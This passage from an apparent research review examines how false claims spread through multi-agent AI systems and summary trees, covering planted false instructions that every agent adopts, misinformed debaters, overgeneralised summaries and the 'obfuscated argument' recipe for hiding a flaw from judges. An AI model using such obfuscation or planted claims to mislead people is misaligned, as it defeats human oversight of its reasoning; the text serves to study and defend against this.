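The same calculation limits true answers. Suppose the truth has the advantage at first, because true notes cite measurements and admit what is uncertain, so that w is 0.5. If each rewriting strips away half of that advantage too, the odds of a false answer fall to no less than

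0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 × … ≈ 0.29

times their starting value. A tree that began with 20% false answers would level off at about 7%, whereas a constant w of 0.5 would bring it down to 0.02% in ten layers.

The halving is only an illustration, and nobody has measured how fast either advantage fades. But if rewriting makes good and bad answers sound alike, each further merge comes closer to choosing at random. Extra layers would then do little to remove false answers, though false answers would not take over.

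### When arguments compete for space

Ghafouri and Ferrara's fourth study comes closest to showing selection. They wrote one text about whether to allow apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes, and another about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each text contained one strong and one weak argument for each side.

The terms "strong" and "weak" come from research on public opinion by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman. A strong argument comes to mind easily and seems relevant and persuasive. A weak one may be equally valid but doesn't occur to most people. For example, denser housing can reduce emissions because people drive less, but seeing this takes a moment's thought, so it is a weaker argument than one about rent, which people already worry about. In the mayor's tree, the note about silted drains is weak and the one about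 jammed gates is strong.

The researchers sent each text through 100 chains, and also sent each argument through 100 chains of its own. They scored survival by looking for eight words or phrases from each argument. In the combined texts, 25% of the strong arguments' phrases survived, compared with 14% of the weak ones'. Arguments for and against did about equally well. When each argument travelled alone, the strong ones had little or no advantage. Four of the eight arguments show the pattern most clearly:

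| Argument | Strength | Survival alone | Survival alongside the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free expression | Strong | 18% | 27% |
| Physical safety | Strong | 28% | 29% |
| Lower emissions | Weak | 34% | 14% |
| The university's reputation | Weak | 38% | 15% |

This looks like selection, because the weak arguments did worse only when they competed with other arguments. Drift would also have removed them from the solo chains.

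However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. With competition, the weak arguments fell by an average of 15 percentage points and the strong ones by 3, but with only four arguments of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The researchers also relied on an AI judge to confirm which of their new arguments were strong.

The scoring may also have produced some of the gap. It counts both "free expression" and "expression" as phrases for the free-speech argument, and both "physical safety" and "safety" as phrases for the safety argument. Suppose a chain reduced the university text to the labels "free expression", "educational value", "physical safety" and "institutional reputation". All four arguments would have survived equally well, but the two strong ones, free speech and safety, would each score two out of eight and the weak ones one out of eight. The resulting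 gap of 12.5 percentage points is close to the 13.3 measured for this text.

Tests with readers only partly support the result. People who read the final version of the university text found it much less balanced than the original. They also gave more weight to safety, but not to free speech, the other strong argument. Their support for hosting the speaker hardly changed.

Even taken at face value, the experiment can't give a value for w, because none of the arguments was false. It shows at most that models prefer what readily comes to mind. This preference could help a false answer or a true one, depending on which is more familiar.

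It does suggest that designers can't avoid selection just by having merges combine answers instead of picking one. A middle reader who must turn three notes into one paragraph still has to decide how much space each note gets. If models behave as they did here, the notes that gain space won't be the most dramatic ones. A false claim that old gates tend to rust and jam might do better than a lurid prediction of disaster, because it sounds like common knowledge.

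### Conclusions wider than the evidence

A summary can also mislead by leaving out the limits of a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many of them it applied to, stated a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

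For example, one study found that a vein procedure was safe and could succeed in patients with a severe leg condition and no conventional options. The model DeepSeek turned this into the claim that the procedure is a safe and effective treatment for such patients.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, had broad conclusions. The second column gives the results for a plain request to summarise, and the third for a request that also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

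| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt may make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

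For 100 medical articles, the researchers also had summaries that experts had written for doctors. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had almost five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion compared with the experts' summaries. These experts may be more careful than most people who write about science. The researchers also didn't test whether the broader claims were wrong, and some findings do hold beyond the people in the study.

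Peters and Chin-Yee tested single summaries, but conclusions could lose their limits quickly in a tree. Given a plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 narrow conclusions, or 60%. An agent higher up is unlikely to restore a limit it has never seen, so if every layer independently broadened conclusions at this rate, only about 6% of the narrow ones would still be narrow after three layers.

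### What later agents can't work out

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, give a precise account of this problem. Let H be everything that a coordinating agent has received so far. They split its risk of failure into two parts,

V(H) + e(H),

where V(H) is the lowest risk that anyone could achieve with that information, and e(H) is the extra risk from using it badly. More thought, or a second opinion on the same reports, can reduce only e(H). Reducing V(H) requires new information from the source.

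They also show that a short, accurate report can still leave out the wrong information. Suppose two inspectors are each free in exactly one of 100 time slots, numbered 00 to 99, and the mayor wants to know whether their slots match. Each inspector may send the mayor one digit. If both send the first digit and the digits match, ten shared slots are still possible, and she may need ten further questions to be certain. If one sends the first digit and the other sends the second, only one shared slot is possible, and two questions are enough. An agent therefore has to choose what to keep based on what the others are reporting, and an agent in the middle of a tree may not have that information.

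Zeng reports that Ao and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) describes a similar loss in a chain of three agents that collect information, evaluate it and decide. The chain lost distinctions that mattered for the decision. This result held up on 500 claims from LIAR, a collection of fact-checked political statements.

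In one of the four-stage chains in *The Decomposition Tax*, the model gemma-3-12B solved 15% of a set of maths problems when each stage saw only the previous stage's message. It solved 55.5% when every stage could also see the original problem, and 79.5% when it did the whole task in one go.

In a three-stage version, the first stage had to list the numbers in the problem and what had to be found. The chain lost 36.5 percentage points compared with one where every stage could see the problem. When the researchers told the first stage to also list the relationships between the numbers, the loss fell to 7 points. This may explain why the request for accuracy failed in Peters and Chin-Yee's study while more restrictive prompts helped in the translation chains, since an instruction to be accurate doesn't specify what the model must keep.

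If only one later stage can see the original problem, it should be the one just after the stage that loses information. For all seven models tested, this worked better than showing the problem to the stage just before the loss. On one of the two problem sets, showing it to the earlier stage was worse than doing nothing, because whatever that stage recovered still had to pass through the faulty summary.

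### Whether newer models do better

Newer models haven't consistently done better in these experiments. In *The Decomposition Tax*, the three newest models lost an average of 23 percentage points, compared with 34 for three older ones. But one of the newest, gemma-4-12B, didn't reliably pass on what the next stage needed, even though it solved 86.5% of the problems in one go. It lost 37 points when its stages couldn't see the original problem.

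Perez and colleagues found weaker attractors in GPT-4o-mini and the larger Llama than in GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama. Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite trend in summaries, where most newer models overgeneralised more than older models. There were exceptions. GPT-4.5 did better than most other newer models, and the summaries from each version of Claude didn't differ significantly from the originals. The researchers finished testing in March 2025, so these results are already old.

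The change in tone is harder to interpret. ChatGPT favoured negative details in early 2023, while Gemini 3.0 Flash moved negative emotions towards neutral in 2026. Companies may have trained later models to sound calmer, but the difference could also arise because the two experiments used different texts and instructions.

None of these experiments ran a long chain with the largest current models. Zeng's results suggest that such models would lose little if they had to pass on everything, but it is not yet known whether they would also be better at choosing what to leave out.

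## Trees of AI summaries and teams of AI agents

Language models have also worked in trees with real merges. In 2021, OpenAI built such a tree to summarise whole books. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to do every step (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). Christiano was one of the researchers, and the project tried out the idea behind iterated amplification on a real task.

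### How the book tree worked

A program cut each book into about 200 passages of a page or two. The model summarised every passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13. It repeated this until one summary was left, usually after three layers of merges. At each step it also received summaries of earlier parts of the book, so it could follow the story.

Every merge combined its inputs instead of picking one, so a mistake could reach the top without being chosen over a correct alternative. Most steps cut the text to between a fifth and a tenth of its length, so keeping one detail could still mean dropping another.

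People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two summaries it had written. Reading and summarising a whole book took a person over 50 times as long as doing one step of the tree. The raters therefore compared each summary only with the text the model had received at that step, so they did not penalise a summary for accurately repeating a mistake from the layer below.

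Wu and colleagues recognised this problem and thought errors might have built up less if raters could consult the original book. But the model could read only a few pages at a time, and the change would have made the raters' work harder.

### What happened higher up

For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the ones people wrote.

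Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than any single step did. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors adding up across layers. The people who rated the whole-book summaries had also read the books, so they could spot inherited mistakes that a rater at one merge couldn't see. Every step in a tree can therefore look acceptable while the final answer is poor.

The summaries being merged also got worse towards the top of the tree. Raters agreed less about which merged summary was better when they found the summaries that went into it confusing, so their feedback was least reliable where each mistake affected the most text. Training the model on all the layers produced no better book summaries than training it on only the first few passages and the merge above them.

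Some mistakes began at the bottom of the tree because a passage lacked context. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. The error didn't have to compete with another summary of the scene, because there was none. It may still have had some memetic fitness, since there is more reason to keep a proposal than a dance when summaries are merged in limited space.

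Other mistakes resembled the assimilation that Allport and Postman saw in people. When the researchers renamed many Harry Potter characters, the model still turned "you-know-who" back into Voldemort. It also added characters from the *Hunger Games* trilogy to its summary of a prequel in which they don't appear.

The tree could also lose information that doesn't seem important in any single passage. If two characters slowly come to resent each other, each sign may be too small to include in a chapter summary, so the final summary leaves out the theme. One summary of Barack Obama's presidential memoir never mentioned that he was president. Similarly, each of the mayor's nine readers might find one small sign of seepage and leave it out in favour of something more striking.

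Telling every node the top-level question seems to help. In a small test, Wu and colleagues added a question about the book to the instructions at each step. The final text contained the right answer to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. The mayor's tree already has this advantage, because all her readers know she wants the most serious weakness.

The project compared different depths only roughly. Another model answered questions about the books better from the summaries just below the top than from the final summary. But those summaries were longer combined, so the extra text may explain the difference.

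### Newer trees of summaries

Models can now read far more text at once, but designers still use trees for very large collections. *SPD-RAG* (2026), for example, gives each document its own agent and merges the agents' reports in layers.

In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) compared merging summaries in a tree with summarizing the whole text in a single reading. They tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on 151 sets of court documents and 194 recent books, each at least as long as a novel. They warn that merging can amplify made-up claims, but their results for an ordinary tree are mixed.

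One automatic measure estimates how well the source supports a summary. On court documents, the smaller model scored 72.9 with a tree and 79.3 with a single reading. The larger model scored 76.3 with a tree and 77.6 with a single reading, and its two scores on books were almost identical. A second measure of support showed hardly any difference between the two methods for either model.

The trees did better at including the facts that experts had put in their own summaries, by about 3 to 7 points in all four comparisons. The test wasn't entirely fair, because any text beyond the model's limit was cut off in the single reading.

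Ou and Lapata also checked the larger model's claims about one novel by hand. About 59% of the tree's claims were correct, compared with 60% for the single reading. The tree had more claims that contradicted the book, 27% against 20%, but fewer that weren't in it. The tree's percentages could come from as few as 22 claims, so one or two claims might explain the difference in contradictions. When the merges also received passages from the book, 73% of the claims were correct.

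The case that merging itself creates many errors is therefore fairly weak, at least for the larger model. Ou and Lapata didn't vary the number of layers, so their results can't show whether a deeper tree would do worse. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives some reason for concern. It finds that AI summaries still contain errors, especially in claims that need reasoning or synthesis beyond the source. Reconciling two reports in a merge takes that kind of reasoning or synthesis.

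### One false claim in a team of agents

A tree of book summaries passes text upwards once, but agents in a team often keep exchanging messages. A claim can therefore come back to the agent that first made it, apparently confirmed by others.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six popular frameworks for building teams of AI agents. In two, agents passed work along a line. In two others, a manager exchanged messages with several workers. In the remaining two, all the agents could read one another's messages.

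The researchers planted one false claim in the first agent's instructions, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if it repeated or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the claim, even in teams that included a reviewer. But the claim had no competing answer, and agents normally have good reason to trust their instructions. It spread because agents reused one another's work without checking it, which differs from the selection that Wentworth described.

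### When spread beats correction

Xie and colleagues model this process much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let x_i be the probability that agent i currently relies on the false claim. Let β be the chance that a message from an agent who relies on it leads a reader to do the same, and δ the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. In the next round,

x_i' = (1−δ)x_i + (1−x_i)[1 − ∏(1−βx_j)],

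where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first part counts agents who keep relying on the claim, and the second counts those who newly adopt it.

While the claim is rare, the square bracket is roughly β times the sum of the x_j. The claim then tends to grow if

βλ > δ.

Here λ measures how connected the network is. It is the spectral radius of the table that records who reads whom. If five agents all read one another's messages, λ is 4. If a manager exchanges messages with four workers who never talk to each other, λ is 2. With β at 10%, agents in the first team would have to drop the claim more than 40% of the time in each round to stop it growing. In the second team, the threshold would be 20%.

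If messages only go up a delegation tree, λ is 0 however many layers the tree has, and the condition for growth is never met because nothing comes back to be repeated. The claim can still reach the top. If each merge has a 90% chance of adopting it, it gets through three merges 73% of the time. So the condition is useful for teams that keep exchanging messages, but it doesn't describe how an error moves up a tree in a single pass. A real tree may contain both processes, for example if siblings share a memory or a manager sends back revised instructions.

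When Xie and colleagues fitted their model to four network shapes, β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, while δ never exceeded 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim. At those rates, nearly any team with a loop in its messages would have exceeded the threshold. The researchers describe their risk measure as a heuristic not calibrated for prediction.

The model would work equally well for a true claim. It has no equivalent of w, because β measures how easily one claim spreads by itself and doesn't compare it with a rival.

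In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) found much slower growth. Six agents exchanged answers to 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Jamshidi measured the spread of false claims with a reproduction number, which in epidemiology is the average number of new infections each infection causes. It was 1.08, just above the level at which false claims keep spreading, and 1.21 in networks with a few very well-connected agents.

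Jamshidi's defence checked claims against outside evidence, gave less weight to unreliable agents and isolated some of them. It lowered the reproduction number to 0.81 and the rate of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. In Xie and colleagues' study, the planted claim spread almost completely. The difference may be partly because they planted it in agents' instructions, which agents probably question less readily than another agent's answer.

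### Central agents and late corrections

In the two frameworks with a manager, every agent adopted the claim when Xie and colleagues planted it with the manager. When they planted it with a worker, 16% of agents adopted it in one framework and 10% in the other.

A manager passes its beliefs to every worker, but one worker's mistake reaches the others only if the manager accepts it. The same is true of any agent in a delegation tree that both assigns the work below it and merges the results. If the mayor mentions old spillway gates when she distributes the report, all nine readers may look for problems with the gates. If one bottom reader brings up the gates instead, a middle reader and the mayor each have a chance to reject the idea.

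Xie and colleagues also argue that a false claim becomes harder to correct as later work comes to depend on it. By the time somebody tells the mayor that the gates are gone, she may already have a budget and a timetable for repairing them. Li and colleagues add that an agent's memory can make this worse if it stores an error as an assumption that later looks like independent confirmation.

The evidence for this is limited. A team that received a correction at the second step had done 1.0 rounds of work affected by the claim, compared with 2.9 rounds at the fourth step and 3.9 at the sixth. These figures show how much work a team might have to redo, but they would rise with any delay, so they aren't evidence that agents became less willing to change their minds.

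The way a false claim was presented also mattered. In a separate test, a false claim that the researchers stated plainly in an ordinary message rarely affected the final result, but deliberately disguised falsehoods usually did. This supports the idea that some false messages have more memetic fitness than others, although these messages didn't have to compete with a true answer either.

### Keeping track of every claim

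Xie and colleagues then built software that sits between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from the record goes through. If a claim contradicts the record, the software sends the message and the conflicting evidence back to the agent that wrote it to revise.

Many claims do neither, and their treatment depends on the setting. The fast setting labels them as uncertain and lets them through. The balanced setting checks them if they come from a central agent, such as one that combines other agents' reports. The strict setting checks them all.

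The record also stores each claim's source, and repeating an unverified claim doesn't change its status to confirmed. If nine readers copied one mistake about the gates, the record would show where it started, and their agreement wouldn't count as proof.

The table gives averages across three frameworks. Tokens are the pieces of words that models read and write, so their number gives a rough idea of the cost.

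| Defence | Final result free of the planted claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Fast setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The fast setting provided most of the benefit at less than half the cost of the strict one. But some results were weaker than the averages, and in one framework the share of results free of the claim fell as low as 58% with the fast setting and 77% with the strict one.

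Finding a false claim wasn't enough to stop it. When the software could check claims but not block them, only 3% of final results were free of the planted claim, compared with 2% with no defence. A warning that the agents can ignore may therefore be almost useless.

The software also needs a reliable source to check against, and the researchers supplied their own knowledge base for these tests. The software could catch the note about the spillway gates only if that knowledge base covered them. These experiments varied the shape of the network but not the number of layers, so they can't show how well the defence would work in a deep tree.

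### When some of the agents have read something false

Xie and colleagues gave their agents little reason to doubt the planted claim. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which only some agents had read a false passage. None of the agents tried to deceive anyone.

The researchers tested three open-weight models on 1,142 questions about common sense, general knowledge and morality. For each question, a model wrote a false passage that pointed to a wrong answer. When a single agent read this passage, accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages usually lowered accuracy by no more than 6 points.

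Tone made little difference. The researchers tested the same false fact in eight styles, including clickbait, rumour and propaganda, and no style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third. An alarming version of the spillway note might therefore fool a model only slightly more often than a dull one, if both are relevant to the mayor's question.

In the main experiment, three copies of a model debated for up to five turns after none, one, two or all of them had read the passage. Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a vote among three copies that answered separately. The same number of copies had read the passage in both cases. Without this comparison, a team could look resistant to misinformation only because the agents who never saw it outvoted the one who did.

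With one misinformed agent, debating was never significantly better than voting separately. When the debates also ended in a vote, debating was 7 to 12 points worse on the moral questions for all three models. Debating gave the misinformed agent a chance to change the minds of agents that would otherwise have outvoted it.

Discussion did help when most of the agents had read the false passage. For two of the models, accuracy was up to 24 points higher than with separate votes, while the third model improved on only some of the tasks. Presumably the agents still had enough knowledge to question the passage once they had to discuss it. Even so, when all three agents had read the passage, the team still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't.

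Becker and colleagues also found that when an agent who hadn't read the passage disagreed with the misinformed agent, it was no more likely to switch to that agent's answer than to the answer of any other colleague it disagreed with. In the first exchange, it was less likely to switch to the misinformed agent's answer, partly because the other colleague was usually right. This comparison comes close to measuring w inside a team, and it suggests a value of about 1 or less.

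The wrong answer spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with its colleagues far more often, which gave them more chances to switch answers. Colleagues adopted the wrong answer in 24–62% of cases when the misinformed agent spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. If the last speaker made the final decision, a misinformed agent in that position could decide the result without persuading anyone.

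True information spread at least as well as false information in most of these tests. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48–81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while a false passage given to one agent did only 25–28% of the damage it did when given to all three. The gap was smaller on the knowledge questions, and one model didn't show it there.

A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised agents' accuracy by up to 18 points when the debates ended in a vote. The warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Adding an agent who listed unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy. By then the other agents had already stated their answers, so the list came too late to affect the discussion.

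The debates used only passages that two AI judges had confirmed as misleading, so the effects are larger than an average false passage would cause. The researchers tested teams of three to five agents but never had one team report to another.

### When later agents correct earlier ones

Errors can also shrink as agents revise one another's work. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models answer questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and all earlier answers. The researchers split each answer into single claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more unsupported or false content.

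In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first to 0.27 for the last. But GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first in this test and Llama 3 last, because Llama 3's average score is identical to the average for the last position. The improvement may therefore be partly due to the change of model.

A further test that changed the order suggests that revision helped reduce errors, though by less than the main result implies. The final score was 0.33 or 0.34 when GPT-5.3 went last, compared with 0.42 when it went first.

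Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The later agent corrected the claim in 35% of cases and made it less wrong in another 19%. It left a false claim unchanged in 21% of cases and made it worse in 7%. In addition, 11% of claims disappeared, which accounts for some of the improvement. Later agents also introduced errors into some correct claims, and a separate measure of factual accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.77.

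These models could compare earlier answers with their prior knowledge of well-known subjects, but the mayor's middle readers have no such knowledge.

This is the only one of these agent experiments that directly compared a shorter chain with a longer one. Chains of two agents ended with an average score of 0.35, and chains of three with 0.27. But the third agent was also a different model, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

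## Two cases in which quotations and citations did not settle the matter

The mayor's middle readers know too little about dams to correct the notes they receive. Requiring every writer to attach evidence, such as a quotation or a page number, might help, because the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates did worse without quotations they could trust. But an exact quotation can still mislead, and a citation can lead to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Both problems appeared in an experiment with film reviews and in a study of medical papers.

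### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought, which also ran the programming relay, asked in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) whether people who each see a small part of an argument can together tell if its conclusion is true. It calls this method factored evaluation.

An expert, who was a member of Ought's staff, read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

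Each judge saw one step, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, while others had to assume that the subclaims were true and judge whether the main claim followed.

Ought tested three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim, and at depth 1 they also saw quotations. At depth 2, subclaims connected the quotations to the main claim, so each argument had about four steps. The main analysis covered 49 of these claim trees and 2,722 judgments, with at least four judges for every step.

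One implausible step was enough to reject a claim. The experiment tested checking claims, not choosing between rival answers.

Ought combined several judges' estimates of the same step by sorting them from lowest to highest, taking the one at a given percentile, and passing the step if that estimate was above a threshold. It chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

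| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so judges could tell almost nothing from the claim alone. Quotations seem to have helped. The second layer may not have helped, because depth 2 produced only one more correct verdict than depth 1, and some depth 2 judges had more text to read. Ought acknowledged that the results don't show a difference between the two depths.

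The results also depended heavily on the settings. The best setting for depth 2 used nearly the lowest estimate for each step, so one very sceptical judge could get a claim rejected. This helped because the judges disagreed widely and tended to be too trusting. On average, they gave even most false claims more than a 50% chance of being true. When Ought used the middle estimate and a threshold of 75% instead, accuracy fell to 55%. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, nine of the 25 false claims passed, along with half of the true ones.

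The difference would matter a lot in a deep tree. Suppose each rejected answer leads to a fresh attempt, and each merge reads very many answers. A check as good as Ought's best setting would multiply the odds of a false answer by about 0.1, enough to offset a tenfold persuasive advantage. The setting that let nine false claims through would multiply the odds by 0.72, offsetting an advantage of only about 1.4. Both figures come from the same judgments, so a designer who tuned the check on past cases could badly overestimate how well it works.

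### Real quotations for false claims

Ought examined the nine false claims that passed. One was that a film features a group of high-school activists. Its supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats".

Both quotations are real, and "kids" and "brats" suggest teenagers. But the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties. Anyone who reads the whole review can work this out from several details, such as one activist's college degree.

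Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. If S is the false claim, q the quotation and t the full text, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

On its own, the quotation makes the claim more likely than not, but the rest of the text cancels that effect. The second expert could quote only about 200 characters in reply, while the details needed to correct the first impression might be scattered over 5,000 characters.

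Suppose the two quotations leave a judge 80% sure that the activists are in high school, and each detail that points to adults halves the odds. One such detail lowers the judge's estimate only to 67%, and six are needed to bring it below 10%. A person reading the review would see all six details, but the six wouldn't fit in the rebuttal.

Even more often, in eight of the nine cases, judges didn't notice that part of the claim had no support. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the film made political statements, that its reception was political, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation can show that something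 is missing.

The note about the spillway gates could pass this kind of check. Its writer could copy a line about rusted gates from the engineers' table, and a middle reader who looked it up would find that the quotation matched. But the footnote that suggests the table is out of date might be on another page, where the reader could miss it.

Requiring quotations can also make true claims fail. Twelve did under the same setting, and in half of those cases the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. For example, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film experimental without using the word. Similarly, the slow rise in seepage at the dam appears only when someone compares six years of readings. A tree that requires a short quotation for every claim may therefore favour claims about the gates over claims about the seepage, even if the seepage is more dangerous.

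The accuracy figures are weak evidence about arguments in general, because Ought's staff knew the purpose of the experiment and chose claims that suited small trees. Ought suggested letting rebuttals include explanations and making the trees larger so that each step could be simpler, but it had tested neither idea.

### Arguments with too many steps to check

Larger trees have their own problem, which Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020). They had people debate questions, many about physics, in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could find.

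In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong. The argument has too many steps to check, and only a few are bad. The honest debater can't point to a mistake and can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would support the wrong answer and has about a 50% chance of being true. The argument now has two halves, that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it. At least one half must be wrong, but the honest debater can't tell which. The dishonest debater then splits each half in the same way. After ten rounds the argument could have 1,024 small steps, perhaps with a single flaw. Someone who checked 50 steps at random would find that flaw about 5% of the time.

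Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be extremely hard to factor. An honest debater can prove that it has smaller factors without finding them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and replies that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those statements must be false, but if the honest debater could always identify a false one, that debater could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the honest proof is much easier to check. They couldn't find a similar sign of dishonesty in the physics arguments.

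A long honest argument looks much like the dishonest one to a judge, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is also right. Ought's rule of rejecting a claim for one bad step doesn't solve this, even if judges have time to check every step. If they wrongly reject 1% of sound steps, an honest argument of 1,024 steps will survive only about once in 30,000 attempts. In one of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments, a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

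They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They thought this might limit both debate and iterated amplification. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since described debate rules meant to avoid the problem, but this is a theoretical result, and it isn't clear how much the rules help in practice.

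The debaters in these experiments were trying to win, but a delegation tree might produce obfuscated arguments without anyone trying to. When a merge receives several mistaken arguments, the reader will drop those with obvious flaws, so the ones that go up the tree will be those whose flaws are hard to locate. Nobody has tested whether this selection happens.

### How a belief about a muscle disease gained authority

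Ought's judges spent only a short time on each claim and had no expertise to draw on. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied medical researchers who had years to check a claim and could look up every source.

The claim was about beta-amyloid, a protein best known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres also produce this protein and are damaged by it. At least 200 articles had said so, and the belief influenced which treatments researchers tested.

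Greenberg searched a large database of medical papers and found 242 that discussed whether beta-amyloid or related molecules were abnormally present in the patients' muscle. He copied out every statement on the subject and recorded the papers each one cited, 675 citations in all. He noted whether each citation supported the belief and whether each paper contained data on it. A second researcher checked a sample that included all the papers with data.

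Ten papers had relevant experimental data. Four supported the belief, all from one laboratory, and two of these probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the belief. Three of those, from independent laboratories, examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28. The other seven had five or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres.

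The four supportive papers received 94% of later citations to this experimental work, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Nobody had published a rebuttal of the critical results. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had also produced two of the critical ones, and it never cited one of them again.

Reviews, which summarise other researchers' work, then spread the belief. Suppose a new paper cites three reviews, and each review cites the same four experiments. Twelve chains of citations lead from the paper to an experiment, but there are only four experiments. Greenberg counted 220,553 chains that supported the belief and 28 that led to the critical view. Of all the chains, 95% passed through four reviews from a single research group.

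A review works much like a merge, and someone who reads only the reviews can't tell what their authors left out.

Some citations also misstated the findings of the paper they cited. One paper found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation chains.

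Elsewhere, a hypothesis came to be cited as fact. One of the original papers suggested that deposits of beta-amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it as support for the claim that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations for this claim about timing, nine led to papers that did not mention it. This drift resembles the way language models made cautious texts about sweeteners more assertive.

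Greenberg then simulated what would have happened if every supportive statement had also cited the critical evidence available at the time. He measured authority with a method like those search engines use to rank web pages. In the real network, all ten of the most authoritative papers supported the belief. In the simulated network, five of the six critical papers became authorities too.

He suggested that the belief might be an information cascade, since repeating the accepted view makes it easier to publish and win grants. But many authors may not have known about the critical results, because no review mentioned them. He also pointed out that a positive result leads to further papers that cite it, whereas a negative one leaves its authors little more to write about.

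This can happen without bad faith. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* gives an example from the lecturer's own work on children's language problems. The lecturer regularly cited three twin studies that found a strong genetic effect, and realised only when writing a review that a fourth study, with very different results, had been missing from the talks for a year or two. The lecturer had worked with that study's authors and knew the findings well.

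This is one of the closest cases so far to selection among experts, because authors chose between rival results and their choices built up over many papers. It shows that a claim can gain authority in a way that depends very little on the balance of evidence. But we can't get a value for w from it, because Greenberg did no experiments to test whether the belief was true. He also studied only one belief, so we can't tell from this case how often this happens.

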